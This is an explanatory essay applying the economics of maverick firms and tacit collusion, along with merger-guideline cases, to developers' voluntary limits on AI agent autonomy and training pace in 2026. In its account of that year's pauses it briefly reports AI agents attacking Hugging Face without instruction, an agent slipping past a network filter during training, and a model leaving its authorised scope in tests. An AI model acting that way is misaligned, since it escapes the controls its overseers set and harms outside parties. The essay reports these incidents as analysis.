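# Maverick firms and risk-tolerant entrants that break industry restraint on AI autonomy

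## What a maverick is and why the idea applies to AI autonomy

In competition economics, a maverick is a firm that has a stronger incentive than its rivals to depart from coordinated conduct, and enough weight in the market for its departure to matter. The usual example is a seller that keeps cutting prices when its rivals would rather keep them high. A similar situation can arise in AI when several developers limit how far their systems act without human approval, or how fast they build and release more autonomous ones, and another developer does not. A regulator, judge or board member then has to decide whether the others were really coordinating their restraint, whether the developer that didn't join them has changed anything, and whether the others may buy it, cut off its supplies or ask for a law against what it does.

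A restraint here is a limit that developers voluntarily keep on the autonomy of their systems, or on the pace of building and releasing them. Incumbents are the established developers who keep it. An entrant is a new, trailing or outside actor that had no part in setting it. Not every entrant is a maverick, since the restraint may suit it, and an incumbent may be the first to abandon the restraint.

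### Coordination, and how one firm undoes it

Competitors can coordinate expressly, by agreement, or tacitly, by watching and responding to one another. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 3*, part of the US merger guidelines, covers both kinds of coordination on any dimension of competition, including product features as well as price. The idea can therefore apply to AI, because how often a system stops to ask permission is a product feature.

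Paul de Bijl, chief economist of the Dutch competition authority, explains tacit collusion in *Misconceptions about tacit collusion* with the example of two ice-cream sellers on a beach. Each sets a price every morning and can see the other's. Either could undercut the other and take its customers for a day, but the rival would respond the next morning and the advantage would vanish. If both think that far ahead, both keep their prices high without communicating. European Union and Dutch competition rules do not forbid this, because there is no agreement or communication to prove, though it harms buyers much as a cartel would.

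*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) works out when such a price holds. As an invented example, suppose a scoop costs €1 to make, customers will pay up to €3, and the beach buys 100 scoops a day. At €3, two sellers split the trade and earn €100 each. A seller who charges a cent less earns almost €200 today, but after that both sell at cost and earn nothing. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a euro earned tomorrow. Keeping to the high price is worth €100/(1 − δ), which matches or exceeds €200 only if δ is at least 1/2. With *n* sellers the threshold rises to 1 − 1/*n*, because each earns a smaller share at the high price and has more to gain by undercutting.

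If one seller's ingredients cost only €0.50 a scoop, half the trade at €3 earns her €125 a day. Undercutting earns her about €250 at once, and in the price war that follows she can still make almost €50 a day by selling just below her rival's cost of €1. She keeps to the high price only if δ is at least 0.625. If the cost gap is wide enough, she earns more in the price war than from half the trade at the high price, so she will undercut however patient she is. Her rival can offer her a larger share to prevent this, but only up to the point where the rival would also do better by undercutting.

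Impatience has the same effect. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two patient sellers and a third who is less patient. The patient sellers can give the third a bigger share of the market in return for its cooperation, but each must keep a share of at least 1 − δ, where δ measures its patience, or it will undercut the high price itself. If their δ is 0.8, they can give up at most 60 per cent, which is enough for a third seller whose own δ is 0.4 or more. Below 0.4, no division of the market works, and the high price collapses for all three. This is why Baker (2002), in *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, proposed rebuilding the analysis of coordination around the single firm that holds prices down where coordination is incomplete.

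### AI agents and the limits on their autonomy

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans toward a goal, works through tasks of several uncertain steps, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using websites. The report has more than 100 contributors, with Casper, Mindermann and Galeev as lead writers.

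The language model at the core of most agents only produces text. An agent framework, also called a harness, turns that text into action. It offers the model a set of tools, runs the tool the model names, feeds back the result along with a memory of earlier steps, and repeats until the task is done. A developer can also use the framework to add a pause, for example so that the software waits for a person's click before making a payment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all ran on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The developers of seven agents had published their framework's code. A small firm can therefore build an agent without training a model, and a programmer with a published framework can often remove the pause.

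AI autonomy is the extent to which a system plans and acts over many steps without human approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by what the user still has to do.

| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any time |
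| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts; the user gives feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all the decisions; the user watches |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists other scales that grade an agent's performance or role instead, so two people who mention a "level 3" agent may mean different things.

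Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and this claim matters most for judging restraint. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one may run unattended on simple jobs. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for organisations that use agents. Its measure is the accountability an organisation is willing to assume, and it predicts that most real applications will stay within the lower three of five levels. Keeping tasks short is not restraint if a developer's system cannot manage long ones, but the developer may be showing restraint if the system can manage them and is made to stop and ask.

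Developers differ in how much autonomy they give their agents. When Staufer and colleagues closed their index at the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's browser Comet worked on its own once the user had given it a task, and the index found no safety evaluation specific to it. The researchers relied on public documents and letters from developers and did not test the products. This contrast doesn't make Perplexity a maverick, because it doesn't show whether the other developers kept a common limit.

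Developers have a commercial incentive to make agents more autonomous. An agent that stops to ask uses up some of the time the customer bought it to save. If all the rivals' agents stop to ask, a developer whose agent doesn't can win customers who want to leave it working overnight. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by 2030, though Staufer and colleagues cite this figure with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest. However, according to the Singapore Consensus, doubts about agents' reliability and security have become a barrier to adoption. Some customers want agents to stop and ask, and a developer that serves them may limit autonomy for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

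The pricing models suggest that how well a shared limit holds depends largely on what it covers. Anyone with an account can see whether an agent asks before it pays, much as they can see a price. But firms cannot monitor the pace of each other's research. Ivaldi and colleagues think tacit collusion over research and development is very unlikely for that reason, and because projects are slow and uncertain. Innovation can also end the future profits that give patient firms a reason to hold back. If in each period there is a probability ρ that an outside innovator wipes out two incumbents, the threshold for δ becomes 1/(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.2 it is 0.625, and at ρ = 0.5 no degree of patience is enough. A tacit limit on pace therefore looks fragile, at least if profit is the only reason firms keep to it. Developers may also hold back because they fear an accident, which these models leave out.

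Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are a further complication. The Singapore Consensus puts them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and notes that release is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A price cut can be reversed, so the closer parallel in Ivaldi and colleagues is a firm that builds a long-lasting factory in breach of a common understanding. Its competitors face a *fait accompli*, since punishing the firm does not remove the factory. The developer of an open-weight model does not even need large production capacity, because other people supply the computers that run it.

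### Three reasons for being a maverick

*Coordinated Effects in Merger Review*, an article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, calls the maverick "widely used but rarely rigorously defined". Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel (2020), in *Endogenous Maverick Behavior*, give part of the reason: every industry has a firm with the lowest costs, yet many have no maverick, so a list of traits cannot fully explain what makes a firm one. They treat disruption as a choice that a firm makes only as long as it is profitable. Anyone judging a case therefore needs to know why the firm is disruptive, because the reason indicates how long the disruption will last and who pays for it. In AI there are three distinct reasons, though one firm may have all of them.

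**Lower costs.** A seller with lower costs is the standard example of a maverick. In the model of Kwoka and colleagues, a small entrant with lower costs but limited capacity faces a dominant incumbent. While small, the entrant sells all it can at the price the incumbent sets. As it grows, its own output lowers that price, until cooperating becomes more profitable. If the entrant's unit cost is zero and the incumbent's is a fifth of the highest price any customer would pay, the entrant switches to cooperating when it can supply a fifth of what the market would take at a price of zero. Kwoka and colleagues see signs of this shift at Southwest Airlines. Its cost advantage over the older American carriers shrank from about 30 per cent to 7 per cent by 2014, and its downward effect on fares weakened on routes it had come to dominate.

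An AI start-up that rents or downloads a model avoids the expense of training one, and may offer long autonomous runs at a price its larger rivals would not match. Cheaper computing is a real saving, but if the firm saves by skipping safety tests, it has shifted risk onto other people, and it acts this way because it would bear little of any resulting harm.

**A strategy that profits from disruption.** A firm may want to disrupt the existing order even if it is no cheaper than its rivals. The Department of Justice observes that small firms often have weaker reasons to go along with their rivals, because they have most of the market's customers still to win. In a two-firm model by Ivaldi and colleagues, a firm with market share *s* cooperates only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − *s*, so a firm with a fifth of the market must value tomorrow's euro at 80 cents or more. They add that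 differences in share often reflect differences in cost or quality. The temptation to disrupt grows where users benefit from being on the same product as everyone else, since a brief disruption can then tip the market permanently. A trailing developer might release an unusually autonomous agent to gather users before its rivals respond, or give a model away to sell a product that goes with it. Either motive can fade once the firm is ahead.

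Some developers have **low downside exposure**, meaning that they would bear little of the harm their AI systems cause. A large company has assets to lose in court and corporate customers who would leave if an agent deleted their records. A firm worth €5 million cannot lose more than €5 million, whether the damage comes to €10 million or €10 billion, and a volunteer who publishes code under a pseudonym may lose nothing. The economics of pricing has no exact counterpart, because a price cut does not ordinarily injure bystanders. The closest is the impatient seller, who ignores losses because they come later, not because they fall on others. Exposure changes with ownership, so if a rich company buys the small firm, the same agent has an owner with a great deal to lose. A buyout would not change a maverick in this way if cheap computing were all that set it apart.

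### The difficulty, and the order of judgment

Antitrust protects mavericks because it presumes that the conduct they disrupt hurts customers. On the beach the presumption is sound, since the high price benefits only the sellers. It may fail when the conduct is a precaution. An agent that no longer stops to ask can please its buyer while harming someone who never bought it, such as the owner of a website it damages. Restraint is a safety restraint if it prevents harm to outsiders, and collusive if it raises the firms' profits at customers' expense. One agreement can be both, for example if it prevents accidents and also spares its members an expensive race, and weighing the benefit against the harm is a separate and harder problem. The Singapore Consensus holds that coalitions usually deal with AI risks better than single companies or countries do, which is close to the opposite of what a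 competition authority assumes about rivals who agree to compete less.

The judgments in a case have a natural order, starting with whether a restraint exists and who keeps it. Developers that stop at the same point for unrelated reasons have no common restraint for a maverick to break. The next step is to assess what each possible maverick would gain by departing from the restraint, what it would risk, and whether anyone would follow. If an entrant has already departed, the analysis compares what the incumbents did next with what they were likely to do anyway. The incumbents' countermeasures come after that, whether they buy the entrant, refuse it access to their models or call for regulation, because the case for each depends on the size and kind of threat the entrant posed. The last question is whether breaking the restraint does good or harm. A competition authority normally treats that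 question as settled before it starts, but in a dispute over AI autonomy the answer can reverse the meaning of every earlier finding.

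## Establishing that a restraint exists and who keeps it

A firm can break only a restraint that exists. In a price case an investigator can usually look up what the sellers charged, whereas the evidence for a restraint on AI consists mostly of what developers announce about themselves. Five checks help in reading such announcements, in this order:

1. What is the developer holding back? A limit on training leaves release untouched, and the reverse.
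2. Who has undertaken to keep the limit? A petition signed by staff does not bind their employer.
3. Could the developer do otherwise? A company that lacks the skill or the computers to go faster is not restraining itself.
4. Can outsiders verify it? If they can't, the limit costs little to announce, and rivals cannot tell when someone breaks it.
5. When does it lapse? An entrant that acts after a limit has expired has broken nothing.

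### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections, including that the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The request itself did not restrain development. Anthropic had earlier called for laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Scientific American reported, but that call did not restrain development at the time either, because the slowdown would begin only if models started building their own successors.

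The actual pauses came after an accident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing "frontier training efforts", meaning work on its most capable models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a narrower pause. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, and it held its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August.

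Anthropic's first pause was narrower still. The company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks for reward. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

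On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything. The endorsements therefore added a second company's commitment to outside evaluators but no commitment to slow development.

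OpenAI's next pause was much broader than its August one. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that by 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered OpenAI's use of these models as agents as well as their development.

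Days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Of the restraints of 2026, this one bears most directly on autonomy, because OpenAI shelved the model over what it did without permission. The restraint may be temporary, since Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) describes OpenAI as not proceeding "at least for now".

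On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law on frontier AI and described Anthropic's own measures as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework". The measures limit four different things:

- **Pretraining**, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
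- **General release.** Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests.
- **Internal use.** It delayed the full deployment of one frontier model among its own staff.
- **Research on successors.** For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to advance later models.

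Press coverage conflated some of these. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applies the six-week delay to the public release, while the Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* applies it to pretraining and treats the release pause separately. The difference matters because a rival that launches a product in December has not taken the step Anthropic put off until January, which was to start training a new model.

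### Whether they could have done otherwise

Restraint is easiest to distinguish from inability when a developer already does the thing it now limits. Amodei accepts that AI models cannot yet build their successors without people, so a promise to prevent that would have no effect today. The 14-day bar does affect current practice. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the non-profit evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

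That finding puts a rough upper limit on the delay the bar causes. If Anthropic had no help from AI for 14 days, it would make a little over seven days' worth of progress, so each new model would set it back by just under a week. The actual delay is smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would set Anthropic back by at most 30 to 45 days.

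A shortage of computing power is harder to separate from restraint, because both make a developer train less. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was straining its computers. A company short of computing power benefits from slowing its training, since it can use the machines to serve customers.

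A safety pause can be distinguished from a shortage of computing power by what triggers it, what the company does with the freed resources and what ends it. A pause that ends when a new data centre opens was probably caused by a shortage. OpenAI's pause later in September came no more than five days after a specific security failure, which points to a safety motive, even if the pause also freed some machines. For Anthropic, the best evidence is how it reassigned staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others. A company merely waiting for chips would want those people ready when the chips arrived.

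The suspicion that the pause was marketing rests on its timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after Part 2 appeared. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its S-1, the prospectus US companies file before selling shares. Anthropic wrote there that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights, the trained parameters, against theft. Anthropic also kept selling new products, launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

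These facts show that Anthropic got publicity out of an old decision, but they also make it more likely that the decision was real. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The rise in the share price doesn't settle whether the decision was real, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, and investors may reward a real precaution as readily as an empty one. The test is whether Anthropic gave up something it would otherwise have done. The delay to pretraining probably passes, though nobody outside the company can say how much it gave up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is right to warn that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term sacrifice for safety, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice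 for reasons that outsiders can't easily see.

### What outsiders can verify, and when the limits lapse

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November and now plans to start in January, but it published neither exact date. Those months are consistent with any delay from under five weeks to thirteen, so "at least six weeks" rests on the company's word. Tech Trenches goes a little too far in concluding that nobody else can audit the calendar, because evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have what Anthropic calls "employee-like access" to its models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the arrangement Amodei proposed in September, under which evaluators can enter offices, use company systems, read internal risk assessments and publish their findings, subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. People with that access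 could check when a training run starts. Checking the 14-day bar would be harder, because alignment, security and safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

OpenAI's limits are harder to check. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Part 2, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes the objections that the proposal names no verifier and no penalty, and that OpenAI's perplexity figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also conceded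 that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

Most of the limits end when the developer that imposed them is satisfied. OpenAI's August pause was set at two weeks, but the company said it would resume the training it stopped in September once it was confident of additional safeguards. Anthropic will extend its delay if it is disappointed with its progress by January, and will release the models it is holding back when the classifiers meet its own standard. The 14-day bar starts again with each model that advances the frontier, though Anthropic calls it an experiment. Anyone who accuses an entrant of breaking one of these limits has to show that the limit was still in force at the time. For example, by 18 November Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* was comparing Google's new model with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which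 has a later version number than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so either the September pause had ended or it did not cover Sol.

### Google, Meta and the Chinese developers

Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 18 November as offering "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts it as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, after Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Google built Neon for long jobs with many tools, and it can direct several Hydrogen agents in parallel, so the release extended AI autonomy and lowered its price.

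A developer can prepare several models together and release them one by one, so four launches in seven weeks do not prove that Google sped up its research. Google also reserved a cybersecurity version of Neon for trusted defenders, and Punto Informatico reports that only selected organisations could use Argon, the most powerful of the four. But the Free Press Journal lists Argon among the models that Neon replaces, so it is uncertain how far Google limited access to Argon.

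Meta's position was roughly the reverse of Google's. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no law enforces the promise. No Chinese developer signed. Amodei's plan leaves China to negotiations between governments, and he also wants the United States to keep its export controls. If a Chinese laboratory slows down because those controls deprive it of chips, it does not count as keeping a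 restraint, because it is unable to go faster.

| Developer | Commitment | Verification | Conduct to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pretraining delayed to January; hold on new frontier releases; 14-day bar; embedded evaluators | Evaluators have employee-like access; the dates come from Anthropic | Released Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; moved staff to safety work |
| OpenAI | Pause from September until confident of safeguards; promise to match embedded evaluators | OpenAI's own statements; perplexity figures from internal code | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol in use as a comparison by mid-November |
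| Google | White House accord | Outside auditors, by voluntary promise | Four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks; restricted access to a cybersecurity version |
| Meta | White House accord; its chief executive doubted the need for a general slowdown | Outside auditors, by voluntary promise | Delayed a Muse model over safety and security |
| Chinese developers | Not party to the accord | None under the accord | Slower progress may reflect a lack of chips |

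### Parallel conduct or agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work within the same four months, and on 30 November they published proposals for common limits within hours of each other. In a price-fixing case, a lawyer might examine that pattern as a possible sign of an agreement. However, it has an ordinary explanation, which is that both companies felt the same shock. Amodei argued that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents of its own. The two companies also limited different activities for different periods, whereas companies that had agreed on a pace would probably have set common terms.

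Their own statements also support this. OpenAI argues that without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down on its own cannot know whether the others are slowing down too. Tacit collusion requires that knowledge in Ivaldi and colleagues' model, so it is unlikely to explain the restraint here. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and he has asked for a limited exemption from antitrust rules. Altman has talked about a joint pause with rivals, which shows that he was open to an agreement, but not that anyone accepted one.

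Amodei describes another way practices spread. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. Competition for staff would thus produce similar conduct without any agreement.

The accord is an express agreement, but it covers controls and audits, not pace. The evidence up to early December shows only parallel conduct on pace by two companies, each under limits it set for itself and can lift. Google's release of Neon therefore broke no common limit, since Anthropic's delay to pretraining and its hold on its releases never applied to Google.

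## How merger law identifies a maverick

When developers keep a common limit, the next step is to work out which firm would break it. Competition authorities have faced a similar question in merger cases since at least 1992, because one of a group of coordinating firms can remove a rival that holds prices down by buying it. The Department of Justice describes such a rival as mattering much more than its market share would indicate, and it asks for compelling evidence of this. The evidence needed depends on the definition of a maverick, which has changed twice.

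### The definitions in the guidelines

In its 1992 merger guidelines, the Department of Justice defined a maverick as a firm with a "greater economic incentive to deviate" from coordinated terms than most of its rivals. The main example is a firm with spare capacity in a market where the others have little. Suppose firm A sells 10 units a week at the high price and could make 40, while firm B sells 40 and could make 45. A price cut would slightly lower A's margin on 10 units and win it as many as 30 new sales, while the same cut would lower B's margin on 40 units and win it at most 5. Firms that coordinate have to settle on terms, then detect and punish departures, so a firm that can expand in secret is also a candidate.

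Two footnotes in the 1992 text bear on AI. According to one, a firm that is not a maverick can use spare capacity to punish a rival that departs from coordination. The other concerns markets where design or quality matters, in which a firm is more likely to be an effective maverick the more of its rivals' customers its product could win. The quality test fits AI agents better than the capacity example, since the developer of a more autonomous agent competes mainly on what the agent can do.

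The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (2010) moved the emphasis from a firm's incentive to its role. A maverick became a firm that disrupts the market "to the benefit of customers", and the two agencies gave four examples:

- a firm whose new technology or business model threatens a strong incumbent;
- a firm with an incentive to lead price cuts or to resist price rises;
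- a firm that can and would expand production quickly from capacity it already has;
- a firm that has often refused to follow industry norms on prices or other terms.

The 2010 guidelines also describe firms that the threat of retaliation is unlikely to deter. A small firm has "little stake in the status quo" if it can grow quickly and customers are willing to switch to it. Retaliation is also weak where competitors leapfrog one another with new technology, because the innovator keeps most of its gains even after rivals respond. Both descriptions fit parts of the AI industry, so an investigator should not assume that incumbents can deter an entrant by threatening to match what it does.

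In the current guidelines, from 2023, the Department of Justice shortens the definition of a maverick to "a firm with a disruptive presence in a market", omitting the words about customers. It adds that a maverick reduces the risk of coordination only while it keeps the incentives that make it disruptive. A merger can therefore raise concern even if the maverick survives as a brand or subsidiary, because a new owner may have different incentives. The loss of a maverick is one of three primary factors, along with high concentration and past attempts to coordinate. Any one of them may be enough for the agencies to conclude that a merger materially raises the risk of coordination.

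The missing words have a limited effect, because US merger law still bars only deals that may substantially lessen competition, so an authority must show more than disruption. But the definition alone no longer separates a disruptor that serves customers from one that doesn't. The 2010 wording would not have solved the main problem in a dispute over AI autonomy either, because none of the three definitions mentions harm to outsiders.

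The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice confirmed on 18 February 2025 that the 2023 merger guidelines remained in effect, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). Many lawyers had expected the Trump administration to revoke them. *US FTC, DOJ will continue to use 2023 merger guidelines in investigations* (Fortes, 2025) reported that the Department of Justice told its staff to use them "until further notice". The heads of both agencies called the text "not perfect" and left room for a revision, so anyone relying on it should check for a later version.

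The European Union's 2004 merger guidelines define a maverick by its conduct or its incentives. It either has a history of disrupting coordination, for example by not following its competitors' price rises, or has characteristics that lead it to prefer a different strategy from theirs (quoted in Bromfield and Olczak, 2018, *The Role of the Maverick Firm Concept in European Commission Merger Decisions*). In 2026 the European Commission published a draft that would replace these guidelines and a separate 2008 text on other kinds of merger. The final version is expected in the last quarter of 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*.

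The draft's most useful idea for AI is "dynamic competitive potential". As Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* explains, the Commission would judge a firm's future importance by factors such as its research spending, its products in development, its access to data or technology and, in some cases, a price far above what its sales would justify. A firm with no market share could count as an important competitive force. An AI start-up that has built an agent but not yet sold it would be hard to assess by sales, but investigators could at least measure some of these other factors.

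### Why one firm can set the price for all

These texts don't explain why a single firm should matter so much. Baker's account starts from the fact that coordination is usually incomplete. Firms hold prices above the competitive level but below the level that would maximize their joint profits, and something has to determine how high prices go.

An invented example, again with ice-cream sellers, shows how one of them can do so. Three sellers each sell 30 scoops a day. Each scoop costs €1 to make, and customers will pay up to €3. Two of the sellers can make at most 40 scoops a day, but the third, Carla, has a bigger machine and can make 80. For one day, a seller who undercuts the others sells everything she can make. The others then retaliate, which costs her €60 whatever the price was.

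At €3, either of the smaller sellers would gain about €20 by undercutting, from 10 extra scoops at €2 profit each. That is less than the €60 it would cost her. Carla would sell 50 extra scoops and gain about €100, so she would undercut. She stops wanting to when the price falls to €2.20, because 50 extra scoops then bring in only €60 of profit. The other two would like to charge €3 but have to settle for €2.20 to keep Carla from undercutting them.

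Suppose one of the smaller sellers buys Carla's business. The combined firm sells 60 scoops and can win only the remaining 30, which at €3 would earn it an extra €60. This gain no longer exceeds the cost of retaliation, so the price can rise to €3. If the two smaller sellers merge instead, Carla's calculation stays the same and so does the price. Both mergers leave two firms with 60 and 30 scoops a day, so an authority that looked only at market shares would treat them alike. Baker therefore argues that finding the maverick helps separate harmful mergers from harmless ones. He would reserve the ordinary presumption against mergers in concentrated markets for cases where nobody can identify the maverick or tell how the merger would change its incentives.

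Kwoka and colleagues summarise Baker's three ways of identifying a maverick. Investigators can check which firm starts price cuts or refuses to follow increases. If that record is unclear, outside events may serve as natural experiments, because a shock to the maverick should move the whole market more than a shock to another firm. For example, if Carla's milk costs 20 cents more per scoop, the price on the beach rises to €2.40, while the same increase for either of the others changes nothing. Investigators can also look for structural features that tend to make a firm disruptive, such as low costs, spare capacity or the ability to expand in secret.

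Natural experiments are the most convincing evidence because they show an effect on other firms, but they are available only when a suitable event has happened. Conduct is easier to observe but also easier to misread, since a firm may cut its price first because its product has fallen behind, without putting any pressure on its rivals. Structural features are the weakest evidence on their own, because many firms that have them still follow the rest of the industry.

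Kwoka's formal model of 1989 treats the maverick as a firm that uses its assets more aggressively than its rivals do. Its different strategy is represented by how it expects them to respond when it raises output. Buying such a firm can be profitable simply because the other firms then cooperate more. Kwoka and colleagues now concede that the model never explained why a firm would adopt that strategy.

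Loertscher and Marx (2021), in *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review*, begin with the firms that might coordinate. Suppose three of the builders that bid for a city's road contracts consider taking turns, with only one of the three bidding on each contract. Each compares what it would earn by taking turns with what it would earn by competing every time. If all three would earn more by taking turns, the market is at risk of coordination. A maverick is a firm whose presence makes the scheme unprofitable when it would otherwise be worthwhile. The risk depends on how much competition the group faces from outside, how strong and how similar its members are, and how much power the buyer has.

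Kwoka and colleagues object that this setting is specialised and that its probabilities are hard to estimate. Even without those probabilities, an investigator can still ask the underlying question of whether the other firms would find it in their interest to hold back if the suspected maverick were gone. If they would compete anyway, or if another firm would disrupt them just as much, the suspected maverick is not what prevents coordination.

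### Three American cases

In October 2010 H&R Block agreed to pay $287.5 million for TaxACT, which sold software for people who prepare their own tax returns. The two companies ranked second and third behind Intuit, and the three together served about 90 per cent of customers. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2011), TaxACT had disrupted this market twice. In 2004 it offered every taxpayer a free return through a partnership between software companies and the Internal Revenue Service. Intuit matched the offer at the start of 2005, and almost all the partnership's other members followed.

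The members also lobbied the government to restrict free offers, and in October 2005 the IRS limited how many customers could get one through the partnership. TaxACT responded in December by offering free filing to everyone on its own website. Intuit and then H&R Block introduced free products. H&R Block said in internal documents that it did so to match competitors and stem its loss of online customers. It also described the purchase of TaxACT there as a way to "regain control of industry pricing and avoid further price erosion".

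Constantine Cannon's *Federal Court Pulls The Plug On Digital Tax Preparation Merger* reports that a federal judge, Beryl Howell, permanently blocked the purchase. In a passage quoted on the competition-policy blog Truth on the Market, she wrote that the arguments over whether TaxACT was a maverick had "not been particularly helpful". The government had offered as evidence a press release in which TaxACT called itself a maverick, which she described as "little more than a game of semantic gotcha". She found that TaxACT was aggressive and innovative, but that H&R Block and Intuit were too. The government can therefore win such a case without showing that the target was unique.

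The Department also sued in 2011 to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile, a smaller mobile network with about 11 per cent of US subscribers. It pointed to T-Mobile's disruptive pricing plans, its improved high-speed network and its aim of reaching a 17 per cent share within several years. AT&T gave up the bid in December 2011, so no court ruled on whether T-Mobile was a maverick.

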